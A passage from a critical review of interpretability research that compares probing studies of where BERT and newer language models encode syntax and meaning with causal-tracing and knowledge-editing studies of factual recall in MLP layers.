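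"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (Tenney et al., 2019) describes its work as exploratory, notes that it covers a single kind of model, and warns that a probe's success does not reveal how BERT uses the information. It also finds that the usual order, in which entity labels come before semantic roles, holds only on average. In a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organization, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked".

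### Ten tasks on a 12-layer BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, used the more common design, with a separate probe for each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. The input to each probe was the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence. As a control, they repeated the scan on a BERT with random weights. The last column of the table gives the layer where the trained model outperforms the random one by the most.

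| Task | Category | Peak layer | Accuracy at peak | Largest lead over random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2% | 3 |
| Which word appears | Surface | 4 | 69.8% | 4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 9 and 10 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 9 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 9 |
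| Subject singular or plural | Semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 9 |
| Object singular or plural | Semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 1 |
| A noun or verb replaced | Semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 12 |
| Two clauses swapped | Semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that the bottom layers encode surface information, the middle layers syntax and the top layers semantics. The results on the surface tasks fit that description. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, but four of the five semantic tasks peak at those layers too. Only the fifth, the replaced-word task, peaks at the top.

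The random-weights control moves some of these peaks. The peak for top-level phrases shifts from layer 7 to layers 9 and 10, and the peak for subject number shifts from layer 6 to layer 9. The peak for object number moves to layer 1, because the random model was close to chance there and did much better from layer 2 onward. That last shift looks like an artifact of the control.

Other experiments in the same study found syntax at other depths. When the researchers clustered the vectors of short phrases, the clusters matched phrase types best at layer 1 and worst at layers 8 and 11. For subject-verb agreement, the best layer was 8 with up to two misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, and 9 with three or four. The best layer for syntax in this study therefore ranges from 1 to 9, depending on which part of syntax the experiment tests.

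### The 2022 reappraisal

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn tested both sets of results statistically. For the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues, they computed the correlation between a task's place in the pipeline and its location in BERT. The correlation was 0.933 when they measured location by expected layer, but only 0.319 (p = 0.44) when they used centre of gravity.

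With only eight tasks, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.319 runs from about −0.50 to 0.84, so the centre of gravity neither supports the pipeline nor rules it out. The correlation is low partly because the mixing weights for proto-roles and noun relations, the last tasks in the pipeline, are close to uniform, which puts their centres near layer 12 by default.

The high correlation is also hard to interpret, because a task's expected layer depends on more than where the task improves most. For every task, the largest gain comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it comes in layer 1. The tasks differ in how long small gains continue afterwards. A task whose gains continue to layer 24 gets a later expected layer than one whose gains stop early, even if both improve most at layer 1. Niu and colleagues found that how unevenly a task's gains are spread correlates with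 the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer does (−0.869). They argue that the data fit equally well with an account in which surface, syntactic and semantic information are present together in all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, since the numbers only express an order. That objection goes too far, because layers are countable steps and their average is well defined. But the average is a poor description of location when the gains are spread over the whole model.

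Jawahar and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all ten tasks, the correlation between the peak layers and the order surface, syntactic, semantic is 0.596. Without the two surface tasks, it falls to 0.269. Many of the differences in accuracy between layers are tiny. Tense accuracy stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11, and layers 6 and 11 differ by 0.1 points. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 sentences has a standard error of 0.3 points, so calling tense a middle-layer or a top-layer property based on these scores would be arbitrary.

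Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much attention to give each token and layer for each sentence. They trained it on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds, recording the top layer after each of 30 passes through the training data. Over these 600 values per task, the rank correlation with the pipeline was 0.503, falling to 0.134 without the surface tasks.

Each training run supplies 30 of the 600 values, so they are weaker evidence than 600 independent values would be. In the only run whose progress is plotted, the layer weights don't settle until around the fifteenth pass, so incompletely trained probes may have lowered the correlation. But the accuracies published by Jawahar and colleagues show the same drop without these complications.

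The labelling of the tasks is a more serious weakness. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense, subject number and object number arguably belong to syntax or word form. If those three tasks count as syntactic, the correlation without the surface tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60. But that leaves only two semantic tasks, and two tasks picked at random from the eight would fit the pipeline that well 3 times in 28. The peak layers are therefore compatible with semantics coming later but are poor evidence for it.

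GridLoc also showed how much the top layer varies from one sentence to the next. The standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and was at least one layer for six of the ten tasks. (The paper's text gives eight of the ten, but its table lists four tasks below one layer.) For swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another.

These seeds changed only the probe and not BERT itself, so they do not test a new pretraining seed. The position the probe attended to in the sentence was more consistent than the layer. For tense, the probe attended to the same token, the verb or its ending, at almost every layer. Tree depth was the only task without such a fixed token.

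### What carries over to other BERT models

Tenney and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 12-layer BERT-base and found the same general order of tasks, with the most important layers for each task at roughly the same relative depth as in BERT-large. Google trained both models on the same text with the same objectives, so this is a fairly easy test of stability.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, ran a harder test by moving to Dutch. They compared BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. For parts of speech and for dependencies, they used two datasets from different kinds of text. The curves of mixing weights were mostly the same for both datasets, so the profile held when the test data changed.

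Multilingual BERT and BERTje both roughly followed the pipeline order, but multilingual BERT's weights peaked at an earlier layer on every task. Both models have 12 layers, so depth cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that a model with many languages and a large vocabulary has to start turning its representations back into specific words earlier.

They also compared word classes within part-of-speech tagging. The probes on every layer of both models correctly labelled 85% of the test words, leaving 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these words, accuracy for small closed classes such as determiners rose until about layer 6 and then levelled off. Accuracy kept rising through more layers for verbs than for nouns, and it fell in later layers for adjectives and adverbs. The overall peak for part-of-speech tagging is therefore an average over word classes that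 change differently across layers, and it could move if a dataset contained more verbs.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, extended the comparison to seven BERT models, each trained on a different language. Some of their probes predicted parts of speech, separately for words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one. (In English, "run" might usually be a verb but is sometimes a noun.) Others predicted the position of a word's syntax-tree parent (the word it depends on) or grandparent. Each peak comes from accuracy averaged over ten probe seeds.

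| Language | Usual tag | Unusual tag | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| German | 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| English | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Finnish | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Swedish | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Turkish | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Unusual tags peak later than usual ones in all seven models. Parents peak before grandparents, as expected, in three models, tie with them in three, and peak after them in one. The peak layer ranges from 5 to 9 for parents and from 4 to 11 for unusual tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann call their results "not robust", but the models differ in training data and some training details as well as in language, so it is impossible to tell which difference moves the peak.

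They mainly propose asking where information first becomes readable instead of where it is most readable. They measured how much each layer adds to what a probe can get from the previous layer. By that measure, the first three layers supply on average 67% of the total gain for a word's parent and 61% for its grandparent. A probe for the parent may do best at layer 5 or later, but most of the information it uses is readable by layer 3. Anyone who claims that BERT *computes* syntax in its middle layers, and not just that syntax is easiest to read there, has to explain this result.

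### ELECTRA, XLNet and the length of vectors

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA, which are trained on different tasks. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. All three models had 12 layers.

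Fayyaz and colleagues pointed out a flaw in using mixing weights to judge how much information a layer holds. A layer's contribution to the weighted sum depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. If the vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long as those at layer 6, layer 0 needs ten times the weight to contribute equally, and the large weight then looks like a sign of rich information. XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than its later vectors. An earlier study had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weights only compensated for the difference in length.

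BERT's vectors have similar lengths at every layer, so the flaw affects the results of Tenney and colleagues less. The researchers warn that even small differences could matter, and the problem becomes serious in comparisons between models. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length before mixing them reduces it.

They preferred to train a separate probe on each layer and score it by compression:

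compression = N × log₂(K) / MDL

N is the number of labels and K the number of possible classes, so the numerator is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the model. The minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed when a probe predicts the labels from the vectors, including the bits that training the probe adds. Guessing gives a compression of 1. A layer scores well if a probe can learn the task from its vectors accurately and with few examples.

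By this measure, linguistic information is centred in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. For dependencies, BERT's compression peaks at 15.25 in layer 8, and XLNet's peaks at 14.13 in layer 6. XLNet's peak is nearly flat, with compression of 13.98 in layer 4 and 14.00 in layer 5.

Fayyaz and colleagues summarize each profile by a centre of gravity, using compression in place of the mixing weights. This makes differences between models look small, because even the worst layers have a compression well above zero and pull every centre towards the middle. Their published scores for dependencies give a centre of 6.5 for BERT and 6.1 for XLNet, while a flat profile would give 6.0. The difference is clearer from the peaks, which are two layers apart, and from the steep fall in XLNet's last layers.

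The researchers suspect that the training task explains it. BERT and XLNet are trained to recover specific words at the end, which may push more abstract information out of the last layers, while ELECTRA is trained to detect whether each word fits its context. This is plausible but remains a guess, because there is only one model of each kind and XLNet also has a different architecture. Fayyaz and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's peak for dependencies then moved from layer 8 to layer 7, while XLNet's stayed at layer 6.

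The English results for BERT-base peak at layer 5 for parents, 6 for tree depth and grandparents, 7 for top-level phrases, 8 for dependency labels and 9 for swapped words. These are all loosely "middle layers", but they span five of the model's 12 layers, so a layer chosen at random would fall in that range about 42% of the time.

### Syntax probes in text-generating models

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025 and found that BERT and its variants still account for 58% of the results. Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model, so there is far more evidence on where probes can read syntax than on where models use it.

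Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested a broader set of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Of these models, 21 were text generators such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. Their main probe learns a projection in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's embedding from its vector at every layer.

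Most of the models with plotted profiles had their best layer in the first half. This loosely agrees with the older view, though "first half" is an even less precise location than "middle layers".

They mainly asked whether a model whose syntax is easy to probe is also good at grammar. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests made of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Across the 32 models, none of three syntax probes was a statistically significant predictor of the overall BLiMP score (p = 0.117 for the main probe).

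This does not show that the two are unrelated. The main probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.35 to be significant. The finer tests are more informative. On tests of subject-verb agreement and of questions with a moved phrase, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the one link in the tree that matters for the answer. In three of four such tests, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If their successes were unrelated and each was right half the time, this would happen 50% of the time.

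Agarwal and colleagues tested each model only at the layer where probing worked best, and they did not intervene on any layer. The models may therefore still use syntax at another layer, or in a form these probes miss. But the results are evidence against assuming that the layer where a syntax probe performs best is the one that determines the model's grammatical behavior.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without training probes. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. At each layer, they measured whether sentences that were close neighbours had partners that were also close neighbours.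 The score is 0 if the sentences' neighbours are unrelated to their partners' neighbours and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

For sentences with matching syntax, the score was above 0.7 at every layer. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, with no clear drop until the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave qualitatively similar results. In these models, meaning is more distinctly associated with the middle layers than syntax, which is present throughout.

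The syntax profile is flat partly because of how the test works. The score compares the last six tokens position by position, and paired sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order. A model could therefore score well in its early layers just because nouns resemble other nouns, without having worked out any sentence structure. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the tokens, which removes most information about order, the syntax score fell at all depths but stayed above 0.4. They regard their results as partial support for the pipeline, since meaning becomes clear later than syntax, but the results don't support a peak of syntax in the middle layers.

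### Reading syntax and using it in 2026 models

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for the layer where models use one kind of syntax. Mary is the one who leaves in "John told Mary to leave", but John is the one who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave", even though Mary is the nearer noun. They wrote 48 sentences of these two kinds in English, Chinese and German, and tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 families.

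Lu and colleagues compared what the models answered with what a linear probe could read from their activations. The largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, answered 79% of the questions correctly, while the best probe was right every time. In all seven models, the best probe did better than the model's own answers. Part of this lead, as they acknowledge, comes from reporting only the highest probe score across all layers and five combinations of token vectors. With 80 options, guessing on 48 sentences would produce a best score of up to about 67%. The best probes for both Gemma models and for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct score no higher than that.

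They then used activation patching on four models to find the layer where copying activations from another sentence most improved the answers to "promised"-type questions. The last two columns of the table show how well probes did on sentences of this type, first with the usual training data and then with every sentence containing the tested verb removed from it.

| Model | Probe peak | Patching peak | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen verbs |
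|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the two peaks roughly coincide in base models, and that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, moves the patching peak ten layers later. If this held generally, a syntax probe's best layer would be a reasonable guide to where a base model uses syntax but a poor guide for a chat model. There are several reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

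In the three smaller models, the probes had mostly learned which verbs go with which answer. Their accuracy fell to 50% or below on verbs they had not seen, so their peak layers show where the verb is easy to recognize. Only in the 14-billion-parameter model does the probe's peak plausibly reflect syntax.

The patching scans also began at each model's probe peak and moved only to later layers, so they could not have found a patching peak earlier than the probe peak in any model. In Qwen3-0.6B base, the effect is largest at or just after the first layer tested and then declines, so the true peak could be earlier.

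Even in the largest model, the ten-layer gap depends on which probe sets the starting point. A probe that reads only the verb peaks at layer 17, while one that reads the verb and one of the names peaks at layer 22, which cuts the gap to five. The second probe's accuracy stays above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25, on both familiar and unseen verbs, and the patching effect stays between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27, so the two ranges overlap at layers 22 to 25. The study also includes no base version of this model, so the only direct evidence that instruction tuning moves the patching peak comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where the probe was reading verbs.

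## Factual recall in early and middle MLP layers

The claim that text-generating models store facts in the MLP parts of their early and middle layers comes from an intervention, causal tracing, whereas the claim about syntax rests mostly on probes. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Later researchers found the same broad region in many other models. But the height of the peak in the measured effect depends heavily on how researchers damage the prompt, and the peak's location is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

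### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher first runs the model on the unchanged prompt (the clean run), then adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject (the corrupted run). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The restored run keeps the noise but replaces one vector, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run.

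Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" summarize the outcome:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

When Hase and colleagues traced a nearly identical prompt, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, its indirect effect would be 0.400, or 43% of the total.

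Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a grid of indirect effects. The last token of the subject matters most because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and this is the first position where the whole name is available. In the lowest layers, the vector there holds little more than the last piece of the name, so restoring it should help less. By the highest layers, attention has already copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt, so restoring the vector comes too late. The effect is therefore likely to rise and fall across layers in any model that combines the parts of a name at one position and then copies information from there to later positions. To link the peak to factual recall, a researcher has to find out which component of the layers produces it.

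### The result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. At the last subject token, restoring the whole vector helped most at layer 15, where the indirect effect was 8.7 points, just under half the total. (An appendix puts the restored probability there at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.) A second group of strong effects appeared in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model produces its answer from that position.

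To find out whether the MLPs or attention had added the fact to this vector, Meng and colleagues restored their outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

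They also ran a severing test, which gives stronger evidence for the role of the MLPs. They again restored the whole vector at one layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that a vector from a low layer helps only if later MLPs can process it, and that a vector from a higher layer already contains what they add. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference between layers.

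Meng and colleagues propose that these MLP layers work like lookup tables. In their account, each one receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds vectors for the subject's properties, which attention in higher layers then carries to the end of the prompt. Their claim is about a band of layers, and they conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. They call the region around layer 17 of 48, a relative depth of 0.35, "middle", while some later researchers call much the same region "early".

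In the same paper, they traced four other models: GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. MLP outputs at the last subject token had strong effects in all four, but the peak layer differed. Attention in the first few layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

Some facts did not fit the average pattern even within GPT-2 XL. The decisive token for the maker of Windows Media Player was "Windows", the first word of the name, and for Madame de Montesson's place of death it seemed to be the title "Madame".

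When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each fact, anywhere in the prompt, it restored the right answer's probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed position. Part of this gap reflects real differences between facts, but part arises because the best window for each fact is the highest of a few hundred noisy measurements, which tends to overstate the window's effect.

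### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of hiding the subject, adding noise and replacing it with another of the same kind, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the facts that Meng and colleagues had used. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effects had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with replaced names, whether they measured probabilities or logits. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced names.

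Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing names to adding noise, because noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training and may disrupt the model's normal operation. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the task of continuing "John gave a book to" with "Mary". On intact prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping one name for the other shifted the heads' attention accordingly, while adding noise left it divided between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

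The researchers then restored the heads that normally determine where the copying heads attend. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, this brought the answer back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

This is indirect evidence about factual recall because it comes from a smaller model and a different task. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, they found a sharper peak with replacement than with noise.

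Part of the gap may instead arise because the two methods remove different information. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both famous European landmarks, so swapping them preserves that information, while noise removes it. An MLP layer that computes what kind of thing the subject is would then add to the peak under noise but not under replacement. Comparing the heights of the two peaks cannot distinguish this explanation from the first one.

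The choice of metric affects which subject tokens seem to matter most. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. When they replaced names, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens as measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as measured by the difference in logits between the right answer and a wrong one. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

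### Why restoring several layers sharpens a peak

When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. They then compared restoring several neighbouring layers at once with adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probabilities, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

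Restoring several layers together may have a larger effect than restoring one, for two possible reasons. If a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still computes its output from a mostly noisy stream and may add wrong information. Restoring both layers prevents this. Several layers may also jointly do something that no single layer can, such as strongly boosting the right answer.

A third reason is that logits convert to probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8.5% after the noise, and restoring any one of five layers adds 0.3 to its logit. Each layer alone then raises the probability by 2.6 points, and the five separate effects sum to 13.2 points. Restoring all five together adds 1.5 to the logit and raises the probability by 20.9 points, about 1.6 times as much. In a weaker region, where each layer adds only 0.1, the sum is 4.1 points and the joint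 effect is 4.8. The strong region's effect is thus 3.3 times the weak region's when the layers' effects are summed and 4.4 times when the layers are restored together, although each layer adds the same amount to the logit in both cases. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% across their metrics, including the one based on logits.

Restoring a window of layers together also makes the location less precise. In the plots by Meng and colleagues, an MLP peak at layer 17 is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. A ten-layer window covers 21% of GPT-2 XL's depth and would cover 36% of a 28-layer model's.

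The following table collects the peaks for GPT-2 XL at the last subject token.

| Measurement | Peak layer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, one layer, noise | 15 | Meng and colleagues |
| MLP outputs, ten layers, noise | 17 | Meng and colleagues |
| MLP outputs, five layers, noise | About 16 | Zhang and Nanda |
| MLP output, one layer, noise | 15, weak | Zhang and Nanda |
| MLP outputs, five layers, replaced names | No clear peak | Zhang and Nanda |
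| How well edits carry over to paraphrases | 18 | Meng and colleagues |

The choice of method changes the height of the peak much more than its position. In the experiments that use noise, the peak stays between layers 15 and 17. These results all come from one trained model and overlapping sets of facts, so they are evidence that the location is stable across some analysis choices, but they don't show whether it is stable across models.

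### Single facts and the choice of edit layer

The peak layer varies widely between facts, which the average profile doesn't show. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and found that many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that the editing methods ROME and MEMIT target. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. Chance probably accounts for some of this spread, since each fact's peak is the highest point of a noisy profile.

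A fact's tracing effects were almost unrelated to which layers could be edited successfully to change it. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and including tracing effects explained another 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the 94.7% of variance explained must come from the contrast between layer 28 and the other layers Hase and colleagues edited (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25). The average edit scored above 96% at each of those eight layers, so their averages are within four points of one another. The figure is a good reason not to edit layer 28, but it is little evidence about whether layer 6 is better than layer 17.

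It also left only 5.3% of the variance for tracing to explain. Most edits scored close to the maximum, so the test could miss a real relationship.

That objection applies less to other experiments in the same study, in which Hase and colleagues used four editing methods to erase facts, strengthen them, and force the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they forced the right answer to a noisy prompt, the task most like causal tracing. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, scores for paraphrased prompts, and tracing effects from the last subject token alone.

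These results refute the idea that tracing a fact reveals which layer to edit. They also weaken the argument that successful edits confirm a tracing result. Meng and colleagues made that argument because their edits generalized to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. But they averaged both the tracing and the editing results over many facts, and two averages can peak at about the same layer even if tracing and editing are unrelated for individual facts.

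The average tracing pattern still holds. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about the role of early and middle MLP outputs at the last subject token. They also note that ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than another. Their results fit the conjecture that a fact could be stored equally well in any of several layers, except that edits worked across a much wider range of layers than the middle ones. This evidence all comes from short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

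### Does Qwen recall facts with attention?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested whether the pattern holds outside the GPT family. They studied 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its larger R1 model.

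When Choe and colleagues restored activations at the last subject token, early MLP layers had the strongest effects in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had notably strong effects. They concluded that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLP layers to recall facts.

Their severing test suggests the opposite. For each part, they picked the layers where its effects were most concentrated, held it at its corrupted values in those layers, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

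| Model | Drop when severing attention | Drop when severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Qwen looks almost the same as Llama on this test. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the test, arguing that it understates the role of attention because information can reach its destination through other attention layers when one is severed. That is possible, but the test does detect some of attention's contribution, since severing attention in GPT-2 XL removed almost a third of the effect.

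To settle the conflict, they ran a third test. They set the outputs of one part to zero in five consecutive layers at the last subject token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In Qwen, zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially, which they took as support for their conclusion.

But zeroing early attention would harm recall even if the MLP layers stored every fact. Later MLP layers can't look up the Space Needle until early attention has brought "Space" to the position of "Needle". The third test therefore shows that the model needs early attention, but not that early attention holds the facts. It also measures a different outcome from the other two tests, since a word can be related to the subject without being the right answer.

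The results are also mixed within model families. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing early attention lowered the count of related words, although restoring attention showed no clear effect. Choe and colleagues call the third test's results inconsistent for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In their appendix, they describe Qwen models as using both MLP and attention layers, a weaker claim than their main conclusion.

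The sample of 100 facts limits how small a difference the study can detect. If the gap between the MLP effect and the attention effect varies across facts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap has a standard error of 2 points with 100 facts and 0.6 points with 1,000. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found a gap of 5 points between the two peaks. A sample of 100 facts is probably large enough to detect that gap, but it is too small to rank neighbouring layers that differ by a point or two.

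In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) reached a different conclusion about Qwen. Their main comparison covers two models that generate text from left to right, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Diffusion models start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen's weights.

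All four models had their main early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also showed a secondary effect in early attention. Park and Jo used more facts, at least 548 per model. They split each model's facts into three groups by the model's confidence in the right answer, and the peak stayed in the same region in every group.

The two studies may disagree partly because Park and Jo restored ten layers at a time, while Choe and colleagues describe restoring one. Restoring ten layers together adds up MLP contributions that are spread over many layers. A concentrated contribution is easier to detect when layers are restored singly, and Choe and colleagues found that attention effects in the smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models were concentrated in the fourth layer. Both patterns could therefore exist in the same model, and running both window sizes on the same facts would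 test this.

The evidence currently favours Park and Jo's interpretation, because the severing test also points to the MLP layers. Early attention seems to matter more visibly in Qwen than in most GPT and Llama models, but there is little evidence that Qwen stores facts there.

### How far the diffusion models agree

The general pattern also held in the diffusion models, though with weaker peaks. These models are a demanding test because they learn by filling in masked words and every token can attend to the whole prompt. Among the facts each model was most confident about, the best window recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama and 77% in Qwen, compared with 31% in LLaDA and 53% in Dream. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with similar confidence, so they conclude that recall in diffusion models is more spread out.

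In the two diffusion models, Park and Jo checked causal tracing against two other methods. One used gradients to estimate how much each MLP output affects the answer, and the other set the MLP outputs to zero in a window of ten consecutive layers. The layer profiles from these methods had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the tracing profile. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, and a 32-layer model has room for only three windows that do not overlap.

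Tracing predicted the best layers for editing in one diffusion model but not in the other. The rank correlation between the tracing profile and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits still succeeded well past the tracing peak. Park and Jo therefore chose edit layers by trying every four-layer window. The best windows were layers 1–4 in Llama, 4–7 in LLaDA, 7–10 in Qwen and 4–7 in Dream. Dream's best window is three layers earlier than Qwen's, even though Dream's training began from Qwen's weights. That shift may mean little, because edits in Dream succeeded over such a broad range of layers.

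In three further pairs of models, the main effect stayed in the early layers and within the subject's name. It peaked at the last subject token in five of the six models, and at the first in DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model made from GPT-2 Medium. Edits to DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token, where 91% succeeded, compared with 62% at the first.

### A measurement at the answer token

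Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, report an early-layer result that looks like further support but concerns a different position. They intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and not at the subject. For each MLP or attention part, they replaced its output with its output on another prompt and computed

score = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y)

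Y is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and Y′ is the same difference after the replacement. They then repeated this with zeros as the replacement. They interpret a part as carrying content if substituting its output from another prompt does more damage than zeros, and as something the computation needs regardless of content if zeros do more damage.

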